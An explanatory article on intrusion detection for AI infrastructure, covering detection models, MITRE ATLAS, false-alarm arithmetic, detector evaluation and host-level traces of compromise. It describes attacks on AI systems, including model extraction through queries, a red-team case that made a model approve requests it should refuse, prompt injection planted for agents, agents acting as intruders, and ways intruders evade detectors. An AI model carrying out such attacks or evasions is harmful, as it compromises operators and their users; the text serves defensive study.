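# Intrusion Detection for AI Systems: Spotting Compromise and the Early Signs of an Attack

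## What is intrusion detection, and what does an AI system add to the things that must be watched?

Intrusion detection is the practice of monitoring computers and networks for signs that someone has broken in or is about to. Detection software reads telemetry, the records a system keeps of its own activity, such as process starts, logins and network connections, and raises an alarm when those records suggest an attack. A firewall, by contrast, permits or blocks connections according to fixed rules, so it does not detect an intruder who uses a stolen password over a permitted connection. Organisations now apply intrusion detection to AI infrastructure, meaning the machines, software, accounts and data that they use to train, store and serve AI models, though most of the ideas are decades older than this use.

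In 1980 the computer security specialist James P. Anderson proposed tools to help administrators review audit trails, the logs of who had logged in and which files they had opened. Dorothy Denning developed the idea into a general model, published in 1987 as *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. She assumed that someone who exploits a weakness in a system will use the system abnormally, so a program with a statistical picture of normal use could find break-ins without any information about the weakness. In her model, each audit record describes an action by a subject (a user, or a program acting for one) on an object (a file, a program, a device) at a certain time. The software builds a profile of each subject's habits from these records, and rules determine what happens when a new record departs from the profile.

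One of Denning's statistical tests computes the mean *m* and standard deviation *s* of a quantity, such as the number of files an account reads in a day, and flags any day that falls outside *m* ± *d* × *s*. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/*d*² of the values lie outside that range, whatever the shape of the distribution. With *d* = 4, the test flags at most one ordinary day in sixteen, as long as the account's usual behavior doesn't change. For a thousand accounts, that could still mean up to about sixty false alarms a day.

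Host-based detection software runs on an individual machine and records what happens there, such as the program serving a model starting a command shell. Network-based detection monitors traffic and can record the same machine connecting to an unfamiliar address abroad. Host-based software gives more detail, but an intruder with administrator rights may be able to switch it off. A network sensor is harder for an intruder to reach and covers many machines at once, but encryption usually hides the content of the traffic, leaving only addresses, volumes and timing visible.

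There are also two main ways to decide what deserves an alarm. Signature detection raises one when activity matches a known attack pattern. If a web application has a flaw that lets a visitor reach files outside the public folder by putting "../../" in an address, a rule that looks for those characters will catch the attack, but will miss it if the attacker encodes them in a form the rule does not cover. Anomaly detection raises an alarm when activity departs from a learned profile of normal behaviour, as in Denning's model. If a data engineer's account normally reads two gigabytes a day from storage and one night reads four hundred, the alarm goes off even if the attack is new, but it also goes off if the engineer has just started a new training run.

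### The stages of an attack

An intrusion usually takes several steps, and each leaves different traces. The first is reconnaissance, in which an adversary gathers information before an attack. Much of it happens where the victim has no sensors. For example, *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists reading a target's conference papers, preprints and technical blogs, which can reveal what model architecture the target probably uses. Reconnaissance is more visible when it involves the victim's own systems. The victim's server can record who downloads a public dataset from it, and a scan for open services appears in the network logs as a run of connection attempts.

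First access is when the adversary gets a foothold, perhaps through a phishing message or a flaw in an internet-facing program. The defender might find a malformed request in a web server's log and see that, seconds later, the server launched a program it had never launched before. If the adversary used a stolen password, the only trace may be a login from a new device.

Once inside, intruders look for credentials such as passwords, access keys, and the tokens that programs use to identify themselves to each other. A host sensor can record a process opening a key file that it has no reason to read. This is often the last conspicuous act for a while, because every later step can then look like something the key's owner might do.

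Lateral movement is the intruder's spread from the first compromised machine to others. Its signs are connections between machines that have never communicated before, or one account logging in to dozens of machines within minutes. Intruders often explore with the operating system's own tools, which malware signatures don't detect, so the defender has to judge whether, for example, an account had a reason to list every user on the network at that hour. In an AI company, the intruder is likely to head for model registries (the stores of finished models), experiment-tracking software, and training pipelines.

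The last stage is exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data. Defenders can monitor egress, the data leaving the network, for unusual volumes and destinations. MITRE notes that adversaries may limit the size of each transmission to avoid detection. They also try to make the traffic that controls compromised machines resemble normal traffic.

Real attacks do not always follow this order. Someone who buys a stolen key, for example, starts in the middle. The sequence still explains a trade-off for the defender, who needs to catch only one stage. Early traces are faint and could easily have an innocent cause, while later ones are clearer but leave little time to act.

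### The catalogues: ATT&CK and ATLAS

Defenders need a common vocabulary for these behaviours, and the most widely used one is ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of what intruders do. It groups behaviour into tactics, which are the adversary's goals, and techniques, which are ways of reaching them. Phishing, for example, is a technique that serves the tactic of initial access. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release for company networks and cloud systems contains 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques, 703 detection strategies and 106 data components. The data components are kinds of telemetry, such as process creation or network traffic flow, so a security team can start from a technique and work out which logs to collect.

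ATLAS applies the same structure to AI. Its July 2026 release has 16 tactics, of which 14 correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers every level of access to a model, from sending questions through a public interface to holding a full copy of its parameters. AI Attack Staging covers preparation aimed at a particular model, such as training a stand-in for it or planting bad examples in its training data. Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, last updated in August 2026, counted 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques under the tactics.

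A 2020 case shows why the two additions were necessary. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes how Microsoft's red team, the staff who attack their own company to test its defences, targeted an internal model that automatically allocated cloud resources. The team sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it mishandled, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused, all without touching the code. A catalogue of attacks on hosts and networks has no entry for most of these steps. ATLAS's May 2026 release contained 57 such case studies, and MITRE now updates ATLAS every month.

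Neither catalogue measures how dangerous an attacker is. The AI company Anthropic mapped 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 onto ATT&CK. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques was a poor guide to an actor's skill. Anthropic expects the difference to lie increasingly in scaffolding, the code that attackers build around a model so that it can chain the stages of an attack together with little human help. A defender who checks for techniques one at a time could miss the scaffolding that connects them.

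### What an intruder wants from AI infrastructure

Some of the assets in an AI company have no equivalent elsewhere, and others are familiar machines that happen to hold something unusually valuable.

| Asset | What it is | What an intruder wants from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The learned numbers that make up a model, and which suffice to run it | A copy to run freely, or to study offline for weaknesses |
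| Training data | The text, images and records from which a model learns | Private or expensive data, or a chance to plant examples that change the model |
| Data-processing workers | Machines that convert and clean incoming datasets | A way in, because they open files from outsiders, and keys to the storage behind them |
| GPU clusters | Linked machines with the specialised chips for training and running large models | Computing power, and the weights and data in memory |
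| Inference servers | The software that runs a trained model and answers requests | Users' questions and answers, the loaded weights, and control over replies |
| AI gateways | Software that routes requests to several AI models | The credentials for all of those models in one place |
| Public APIs | The interfaces through which customers' programs query a model | Answers with which to train a copy, leaked training data, or a disrupted service |
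| Agents | AI models that act through tools, such as a command line, over many steps | The agent's permissions |

MITRE grades each technique in ATLAS by the evidence behind it: "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "Realized" if real attackers have used it. The grades help separate present threats from possible ones. Theft of AI files through ordinary network intrusion is graded Realized, and so is model extraction, in which an adversary queries a model repeatedly and trains a second model to imitate the saved answers. Two attacks on training data through the same query interface are graded only Feasible: testing whether a particular record was in the training set, and reconstructing data from the model's confidence scores. Flooding a pay-per-use service with requests to run up the victim's bill is also graded Feasible.

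Agents need separate attention because attackers can both target them and use them to move further. They commonly have more permissions than a standard user account. An attacker may be able to use those permissions without stealing anything, by planting instructions in a web page or database that the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a MITRE research centre, investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight. It mapped the attack patterns onto ATLAS and looked for chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on and that might therefore be the best places for a sensor. Agents can also be the intruders, as they were in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

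### Compromise and preparation

Defenders of these assets have two tasks, which call for different evidence. The first is to find what is already compromised, meaning any machine, credential, model, dataset or program that an intruder controls or has altered. The evidence for this is inside the defender's own systems. Questions such as whether someone else holds a particular key have definite answers, even if those answers are hard to get.

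The other task is to recognise an attack that is still in preparation. The evidence is mostly behaviour that harmless people also show, such as academics probing models for weaknesses or large customers sending millions of queries. Some preparation leaves the defender no evidence. An adversary can test an attack on an offline copy of the model, or confirm it against the real one with a handful of queries.

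Attackers who use an AI model to write malicious software also leave a record with the company that runs the model, whereas they could once do this work unobserved on a private machine. That company is usually not the target of the attack. Of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study, 560 had used its models to prepare attacks, for example by writing malicious software, while 54 had used them for lateral movement, according to IT-Online. These figures cover only attackers whom Anthropic caught and could study in detail, so they do not show how much preparation goes unseen.

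With a public API, the two tasks can be impossible to separate. A customer with a valid account can steal a model by using its answers to build a copy, without compromising any machine or password. A search for compromised assets would miss this theft, which can be detected only from the pattern of queries.

### Are the methods for AI systems missing?

On AI systems, the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on AI Threat Detection* says there are "no specific methods to detect when such systems have been compromised". It argues that good cybersecurity practice combines prevention, detection and recovery, so organisations that use AI cannot fully follow it without a means of detection. The University of Oxford programme aims to build a tool that continuously checks an AI system's data inputs, models and surrounding software for signs of compromise. It also plans a database of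 attacks and responses, covering several types of attack and model, to test how accurate such detection is.

Conventional intrusion detection still applies to parts of an AI system. An inference server is a program on a computer, and when it unexpectedly starts a command shell, a host sensor records the event just as it would for a web server. MITRE's ATLAS labels phishing, the exploitation of internet-facing programs and the theft of files over a network as "Enterprise" techniques, and cross-references the first two to entries in ATT&CK. Guidance on AI agents from the United States and its allies similarly treats agent security as a matter for established cybersecurity frameworks, according to the summary in National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026).

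Incident records also provide some evidence. *安全なAIモデルを使っても安心できない 攻撃者が狙う「AIの外側」*, an article in the Japanese trade outlet @IT, reviews about 9,900 entries from August 2024 to August 2026 in the OECD's public database of AI incidents and hazards. It classes about 240 of them, some 2%, as attacks on AI itself, and finds familiar methods used against a new target: abuse of permissions, tampering with suppliers' software, and ransom demands. But the database draws on press reports, and the classification is the author's own. An attack that quietly changes a model's answers is less likely to be reported in the press than one that locks a company's files, so the count probably leans towards attacks that existing tools can already find.

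The Oxford claim is much more convincing when applied to the model. @IT points out that an attacked AI system can keep working exactly as designed while producing wrong output. It returns no error, and the failure goes unrecorded unless the person who receives the answer notices it. A model with a hidden flaw runs in the same process and from the same file as a sound one, so a host sensor has nothing to compare. Even here, "no specific methods" is a slight overstatement, because a defender can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights and check it later. That check will detect a swapped or edited file, but not bad training data that shaped the model before the fingerprint was taken.

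Queries are also hard to monitor because each one may be legitimate even when the collection is suspicious. Part of the problem is missing telemetry. According to CyberDefenders, most security teams neither log model queries to catch extraction nor audit the prompts and tool calls of their language models. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) argue in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that traditional security models remain essential but do not fully capture the attack paths AI introduces. This position is more moderate than Oxford's and fits the evidence better. A company that monitors its servers and accounts well has covered much of its AI infrastructure, but it may still be unable to tell whether the model on those servers is the one it meant to train.

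## How often will an alarm be right, and how can a detector be tested?

A company that keeps all the right logs still has to decide which entries a person should examine. Attacks are so rare among ordinary events that even when a detector has a very low error rate, almost all of its alarms can be false. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how serious this problem is.

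Let *b* be the base rate, the share of all observed events that belong to a real attack. Let *t* be the detection rate, also called recall, which is the share of malicious events that raise an alarm, and let *f* be the false positive rate, the share of harmless events that raise one anyway. Out of *N* events, *bN* are malicious, and *tbN* of them raise an alarm. The other (1 − *b*)*N* events are harmless, but *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of them raise an alarm too. Precision, the share of alarms that point to a real attack, is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and *N* cancels out:

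precision = *tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose an AI company records 10 million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious events and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. On an average day it raises 9.9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 9.9 / 10,010, or about 0.1%.

People tend to expect a much higher figure because they take "catches 99% of attacks" to mean "is right 99% of the time", a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Catching more attacks hardly helps, since a detector that caught all ten would still raise 10,000 false alarms. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth, however, raises precision almost tenfold. For half of the alarms to be true, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate, here one in a million.

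Axelsson's example was a small office network with two intrusions a day among 100,000 events. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that missed nothing would have a precision of 66%, and one that caught 70% of intrusions would still reach 58%. At 1 in 1,000, precision would fall to about 2%. He found that several detectors in published tests had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. He acknowledged that the number of intrusions was a guess, but he expected the problem to get worse because faster computers produce more records and attacks were unlikely to increase as quickly.

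The base rate also depends on what counts as an event. Suppose the 10 million events come from 1,000 accounts, one of which an intruder controls. A detector that judges each account on its whole day of activity has a base rate of 1 in 1,000. With the same 99% detection rate and 0.1% false positive rate, its precision would be about 50%. Keeping the false positive rate that low is difficult, because each account produces about 10,000 events a day and the event-level detector would raise about ten false alarms on every innocent one.

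Grouping alarms can still save a lot of work. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on data from customers of a large technology company's security services. On a cloud server that attackers had taken over to mine cryptocurrency, a detector called Nodlink flagged about 67,000 items. Many were repeated runs of the same program, and grouping the repeats left 433 distinct entities, 112 of them malicious. An analyst could check 433 entities, though these came from a single machine on the first day of the attack.

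### Requiring a second signal

Defenders can also wait for two signals to agree before they raise an alarm. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an alarm is right equal the odds of an attack before the alarm multiplied by *t*/*f*. In the example, the odds before the alarm are 1 to 1,000,000 and *t*/*f* is 990, so one alarm raises the odds to about 1 to 1,000. If another detector of the same quality independently flags the same event, the odds rise by another factor of 990, to about even.

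The daily counts give the same answer. The added detector confirms 99% of the 9.9 true alarms, leaving 9.8, and 0.1% of the 10,000 false alarms, leaving 10. Precision rises to just under 50%, while the detection rate falls only from 99% to 98%.

| When the alarm goes off | Attacks caught per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector fires | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Either of two independent detectors fires | 10.0 | 20,000 | 0.05% |
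| Both fire, errors independent | 9.8 | 10 | 49.5% |
| Both fire, and they share 1% of their false alarms | 9.8 | 100 | 8.9% |
| Both fire, and they share 10% of their false alarms | 9.8 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Both fire, and they always err together | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

The gain depends on the detectors being independent, meaning that a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. But real signals often have a common cause. For example, if one detector looks for new programs starting on an inference server and another looks for connections to unfamiliar addresses, an engineer who installs a new release may set off both within a minute. As the table shows, most of the gain disappears if the detectors share even a tenth of their false alarms.

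A company can check in its own records whether two detectors are independent. If they are, and each has a false positive rate of 0.1%, both should flag the same harmless event about ten times a day out of 10 million events. If they do so hundreds of times, they are partly measuring the same thing. Detectors that use different telemetry, such as a host sensor and a network sensor, are less likely to have this problem. They are also harder to disable together, because an intruder who switches off logging on a machine disables every detector that relies on those logs. However, requiring both detectors to agree makes evasion easier in one respect, since an intruder who gets past either one raises no alarm.

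### Catching more or alarming less

Most anomaly detectors calculate a score for each event and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Researchers plot this trade-off as a ROC curve, which shows the detection rate at each false positive rate, and often summarise it by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so an AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

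A detector can have an excellent ROC curve and still be useless, because the curve does not depend on the base rate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. With one malicious event for every hundred harmless ones, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. The paper recommends reporting precision and recall for rare events. Plain accuracy is even less informative, because a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.9999% of events correctly in the worked example.

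Analysts' time limits how low the threshold can go. If triage takes five minutes per alarm, the 10,000 daily alarms in the example would take more than 800 hours, or over a hundred eight-hour shifts. A team that can examine 100 alarms a day needs a detector with a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000, even if that detector misses more attacks. Language models can do some of the triage, but they also make errors.

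Real detectors can miss most malicious events under such a limit. In *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Zhao and Hassan (2026) built a simple network detector and measured how much it caught on four public datasets as they tightened its false positive rate. At 1% it caught 94% of malicious events on one dataset, 62% on another, 9% on a third and none on the fourth. At 0.1% it caught 34% on one dataset and less than 4% on each of the others. The detector was competitive with published systems, ranking first against five of them on two of the four datasets. The worked example's assumption of 99% detection at a 0.1% false positive rate is therefore generous.

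Too many false alarms also change how people respond to true ones. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, so he turned to research on operators of power stations, mills and ships. It suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device long before half of its alarms were false. He also recalled old advice that an intruder should strike while a building is in normal use, when the guards are used to false alarms from the burglar alarm. Someone who can deliberately trigger harmless-looking alarms on a network could similarly make staff less likely to respond to a real attack.

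One common way to set a detector's threshold is to run it over a period without attacks and use the highest score. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) point out in *Where the Numbers Come From* that the length of the period then determines the false positive rate. If the period contains *n* harmless events and normal behaviour does not change afterwards, the next harmless event exceeds the threshold with probability 1/(*n* + 1). A threshold set from 100,000 events would therefore produce about 100 false alarms on a day with 10 million harmless events. When Moon and colleagues calibrated one detector on smaller samples of the same day, its median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464.

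### Why laboratory results do not carry over

In 2010 the network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why anomaly detection was so popular in research but rarely used in practice. Their paper, *Outside the Closed World*, argues that intrusion detection differs from the tasks at which machine learning does well. A shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, whereas every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and one missed attack can be very expensive. Machine learning is also better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from ordinary activity and has to treat everything else as suspicious.

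Sommer and Paxson also described a semantic gap between "unusual" and "malicious". When an alarm is raised because an account has behaved oddly, an analyst still has to find out whether the behaviour is malicious. Network traffic varies so much from hour to hour that oddities are common, and few organisations will publish recordings of it because they contain private data. Researchers therefore test on old or artificial traffic that is more regular than real traffic. Sommer and Paxson still saw a use for machine learning, but advised researchers to pick a narrow kind of attack, explain why a particular method should find it, and study the errors as closely as the successes.

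A decade later, Arp and colleagues found that such problems were still widespread. They looked for ten errors in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences, including work on malware and network intrusion.

| Error | What goes wrong when researchers test an intrusion detector |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not resemble the activity that the detector will meet in use |
| Inaccurate labels | Some attacks carry the label "harmless", or the reverse |
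| Data snooping | Training draws on information from the test data or from the future |
| Spurious correlations | The detector learns an accident of the dataset, such as the attackers' address range |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune the threshold on the test data |
| Inappropriate baseline | There is no comparison with a simple method |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The paper reports a figure such as accuracy, which hides the false alarms |
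| Base-rate fallacy | Researchers take a low false positive rate to mean few false alarms |
| Laboratory-only evaluation | Nobody tries the detector under realistic conditions |
| Inappropriate threat model | The test leaves out attackers who adapt to the detector |

Every paper had at least three of the errors. Sampling bias affected 90% of them at least partly, and data snooping 73%. The base-rate fallacy itself was less common, with 10% of papers clearly committing it. Arp and colleagues surveyed the papers' authors, and all 49 who replied agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the errors.

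Arp and colleagues also reran some of the experiments. Kitsune, a network detector built from neural networks, calculates 115 features for every packet. Its developers had tested it on a two-hour recording of a small network in which the Mirai malware starts to spread. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that only counts the packets in each ten-second window and raises an alarm when the count is outside its usual range. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The recording was too easy a test because the attack flooded the network and all harmless traffic seemed to stop when it began. Success on this recording therefore does not show that either method would find an intruder on a real network.

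Newer studies mostly repeat these findings, even though the detectors have become more sophisticated. Many detectors now build a graph of which machines connect to each other or of which programs touch which files. The second kind is called provenance-based. Zhao and Hassan found that one network detector, Pikachu, used the labelled test data to set its threshold. With that threshold, it exposed 59.6% of the attack campaigns in a dataset from Los Alamos National Laboratory. When they fixed the threshold beforehand, as a real user would have to, it exposed none. Moon and colleagues inspected the released code of nine provenance-based detectors and found that four used the test labels to choose a model or a threshold. For two of the four, Orthrus and Velox, ending this practice lowered the main score by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, but did not change which did better.

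The way researchers count successes can matter even more. A provenance-based detector called ThreaTrace has a reported precision of 93.8% on one dataset, but Moon and colleagues found that only 7 of its 994 alarms, or 0.7%, were for items labelled as part of an attack. The higher figure comes from a rule that counts every attack item within two steps of an alarm as detected and ignores false alarms close to an attack. An analyst might well find an attack by looking around a nearby alarm, but the workload depends on the share of alarms that are right, which the 93.8% figure doesn't measure.

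Simple methods still do surprisingly well. Zhao and Hassan's detector has no neural network and ran up to 575 times faster than the slowest system in their comparison, although two more elaborate systems beat it on the other two datasets. In 2025, Bilot and colleagues had already found that a small neural network matched or beat far more complex provenance-based detectors.

Xiao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about real use. The five provenance-based detectors had an average AUC of 61% on the mining attack and 57% on a long-running theft of information, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In the theft, the attacker had broken in before anyone installed a detector, so the training data already contained malicious activity. On a machine whose users did new things every day, three of the detectors had false positive rates above 23% with no attack under way. Nodlink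 did much better than the rest on both attacks, with AUCs above 92%. It did well on the mining attack because it examines the text of commands, and the attackers had disguised theirs in an unusual encoding. This fits Sommer and Paxson's advice to look for a specific difference. But Xiao and colleagues selected their attacks from the alarms of a rule-based detector, so the test leaves out attacks that such rules miss.

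*Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that paired Suricata, an open-source signature detector, with a machine-learning classifier. The classifier scored well on benchmark data but hardly reacted to attacks on live laboratory traffic, where Suricata did most of the useful detection. Raising an alarm only when the two agreed could not catch more attacks than Suricata alone. The live test had just five sessions, so it is weak evidence of how often a classifier that does well on benchmarks fails on live traffic.

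### Datasets, replays and staged intrusions

A labelled dataset is a record of activity in which the entries belonging to an attack are marked. *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026) uses one from eight simulated company networks, complete with mail servers, file shares and firewalls. Software generates the normal activity, and the attack steps begin at known times, so every log line can be labelled correctly. Such datasets let researchers compare detectors on identical data, but simulated users are too predictable. Xiao and colleagues measured this for a dataset from exercises run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. For over 96% of processes in the dataset, less than a fifth of the log entries were of a kind absent from the training data. On a real machine, this was true of only about 65% of processes, and for another 20% every entry was of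 a new kind. Machines on which AI researchers launch new code every day are probably more like the real machine.

The mix of events in a test set can also make precision misleading. In the test portion of another DARPA dataset, OpTC, 97.6% of the events belong to attacks. Zhao and Hassan's simple detector had a precision of 98.6% on this data, even though it flagged 59% of the harmless events. With the traffic of the worked example, a detector with that false positive rate would raise nearly six million false alarms a day, even if it caught all ten attacks. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate of the test data.

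If a team replays a recorded attack into its company's own traffic, the false alarms come from activity that the detector will really face, and the team can repeat the test after each change to the detector's rules. But a recording doesn't react to the defenders, and inserting it may leave traces that reveal the attack. One of Zhao and Hassan's four datasets adds scripted attacks to traffic from a large network. They consider it the weakest because real attacks may not follow the same pattern.

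The attackers in recorded data also made no attempt to evade the detector under test. Zhao and Hassan simulated an intruder who adds harmless-looking connections from a machine the intruder already controls. On the Los Alamos data, adding two connections per attack hid all 352 malicious connections that a detector called Argus had caught. This intruder knew the detector's inner workings, so the result is close to a worst case. On a different dataset, even fifty added connections hid nothing from Argus.

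In a staged intrusion, a red team breaks into the live systems with permission. This tests the whole chain, including whether logging was switched on, whether an analyst opened the alarm, and whether anyone could cancel the stolen key. The main weakness is the small number of trials. A defence that catches only 75% of such attacks would still catch all ten in a set of ten about one time in eighteen. Measuring a very low false positive rate takes far more data, though the data is easier to collect. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a team needs about three million independent harmless events with no false alarms.

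Moon and colleagues propose six rules for reporting any such test:

- count an alarm as correct only if the flagged item itself belongs to an attack
- report results for fixed numbers of alarms
- train the detector several times and report the spread
- keep test labels out of every choice of model or threshold
- train on earlier data than the test uses, and report the time to the first alarm
- publish the individual scores

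The repeated training matters because results can vary widely between runs. Zhao and Hassan ran one detector ten times, using a different random sample to set its threshold each time, and its detection rate on one dataset varied by 70 percentage points.

### Measuring time as well as accuracy

An alarm raised after data has been stolen mainly helps investigators. Time to detection runs from the intruder's first malicious action to the first alarm about it. Time to response runs from that alarm until the defenders stop the intruder, for example by disconnecting a machine. Accuracy figures include neither, so a detector that finds every attack a day late scores the same as one that finds them within seconds.

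Zhao and Hassan measured part of this delay by replaying events to the detectors in the order they arrived. None of the 18 combinations of detector and dataset could raise an alarm as an event arrived, because the software first collects events into a window and then analyses them together. The median wait was 40 minutes, long enough for an intruder copying one gigabyte a second to remove 2.4 terabytes. Faster computers would not help much, because Argus could process the Los Alamos data at five times the original speed but still had to collect an hour of events before scoring any of them. Shorter windows reduce the wait but can split an attack into pieces too small to recognise. On the OpTC dataset, two detectors did best with the longest windows, but Argus scored 0.76 out of 1 with 6-minute windows and only 0.03 with 150-minute windows.

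Alarms then wait for analysts, which adds further delay. Moon and colleagues simulated a policy that passes on at most ten alarms per period. On one dataset, the detector flagged two items from a real attack, but neither was passed on because earlier alarms had filled the quota. On another dataset, the policy passed on alarms for both attacks with a limit of ten, but for neither with a limit of five. A staged intrusion is the best way to measure the rest of the response because it involves the people who would have to act.

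### Public attack data for AI infrastructure

Very little public data comes from attacks on AI infrastructure. The case studies in MITRE's ATLAS describe what attackers did, but testing a detector requires the underlying logs. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) points to a public, synthetic dataset of hostile use of language models. It might help to test a monitor that reads queries, though invented attackers may not behave like real ones. For agents, *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) offers an open framework for training models to find attacks in traces, the step-by-step records of what agents did. Its examples include an agent deleting a database and another scanning a network.

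*InferD* (2026) is a honeypot, a decoy system with no legitimate users, that imitates an AI inference server. Its code and event log format are public, so other organisations can collect attacks in a comparable form. The published material does not include a collection of captured attacks.

None of these sources includes host, network and account logs from a real intrusion into a training cluster or model store, together with weeks of ordinary activity from the same machines. A test of a whole AI company's defences would need such data most. The attack database that the Oxford programme plans could provide some of it. Until such data exist, general datasets can test whether a detector notices a stolen password or an unexpected command shell, since these leave much the same traces on an AI server as on any other. But each company has to measure the false positive rate on its own logs, because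 the rate depends on what is normal for a particular cluster.

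## Which traces show that the machines running AI have been broken into?

A break-in can leave traces in five kinds of records from the machines that run AI: processes, accounts and keys, changes to the cluster, network connections, and GPU activity. Almost every trace could also have a harmless explanation, so an analyst needs to know which program or account was responsible and what it did next.

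### Processes

When one program starts another, the operating system records the first as the parent and the second as the child. A worker that converts uploaded datasets normally starts the same few children every day, or none. If an attacker gets code running in the worker, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026, the next record often shows it starting a command shell or a download tool. The security company Elastic advises defenders to list every program that opens datasets or model files from outsiders, and to give high priority to any unexpected child. Defenders can't identify the attacker's commands by account name, because they run under the worker's own account.

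Elastic says that rules it already sells cover several stages of the Hugging Face intrusion, though it does not claim complete coverage. It matched the rules to published descriptions after the event, so it is claiming that they would have raised alarms, not reporting that they did.

Some malicious code runs without starting a suspicious child process. In October 2026, attackers published a poisoned release of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source AI gateway. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the attackers put their code in Python's startup files, so it ran whenever Python started, even if nothing loaded LiteLLM. Python starts constantly on machines used for AI, so another start isn't a warning sign. A change to the startup files is a much better sign, but only a sensor that records file changes will detect it.

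### One rule, written out

A rule for the data worker could be as simple as this:

An intrusion detection system should raise an alarm when a service that handles files or requests from outsiders starts a shell, a script interpreter or a download tool.

Ordinary machine-learning work would set this rule off all day.

| Legitimate work | Why the rule goes off | What would clear it |
|---|---|---|
| A worker unpacks a compressed dataset | It uses a shell command to do so | The command touches only the dataset |
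| A job loads data in parallel | Python starts more copies of Python | The copies run the same code as the parent |
| An inference server compiles code for its GPU | It calls the compiler through a script | It happens just after the server starts |
| A job installs a missing package | It starts an installer, which downloads files | The files come from the company's own package store |
| A workflow engine runs a nightly script | Starting shells is its purpose | The script matches the approved version |
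| An engineer investigates a fault | The engineer opens a shell through the service | The engineer confirms it |

More context can narrow the rule:

> Raise an alarm if (A) and (B) are true and, within ten minutes, the new process or any process it starts
> (C) reads a credential that this service does not normally read,
> (D) runs or loads code from a temporary folder, or
> (E) connects to an address that this service has not contacted in the past 30 days,
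> unless a planned release of the service is under way.

Suppose a company converts 20,000 datasets a day and 1% of the conversions use a shell. The simple rule raises 200 false alarms a day from this work alone. If 1% of those 200 conversions also meet (C), (D) or (E), the narrower rule raises two a day.

Other work will still set off the narrower rule. An inference server may compile code and then load it from a temporary folder, which meets (D). The team can exempt that folder, but an intruder can then hide a program there. Similarly, an intruder who controls the release process can use the exemption for planned releases to avoid setting off the rule.

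*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Microsoft, 2026) gives a comparable rule. It matches when a parent process's command line names one of three AI programs, the child process is a shell, a download tool or Python, and the child's command contains one of six strings. One of these strings is the path of the file that exposes the settings of a container's main process, which often include its keys. Microsoft labels the rule as having few false positives but gives no measured rate, and it warns that a single match may be an administrator at work. An intruder could also evade the rule by accident, because a program started by the gateway normally inherits a copy of the gateway's settings, and the intruder could print the keys from that copy without naming the file.

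### Accounts and keys

A program's use of its credentials should vary less than a person's. An inference server might use its key only to read one model from one storage location, always connecting from the same few addresses. Defenders can therefore watch for the key being used from a new address or to make a new kind of call.

Credential thieves often make unusual API calls before they do any harm. In 2024 the security company Sysdig found attackers testing stolen credentials for AI services without sending a genuine prompt. They checked what each credential could do, what its usage limits were and, where possible, whether logging was on. A logging check is suspicious when it comes from a key that has only ever sent prompts. Within about four and a half hours of the October LiteLLM attack, the thieves were already testing which AI models they could reach with stolen Amazon cloud credentials,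 according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*.

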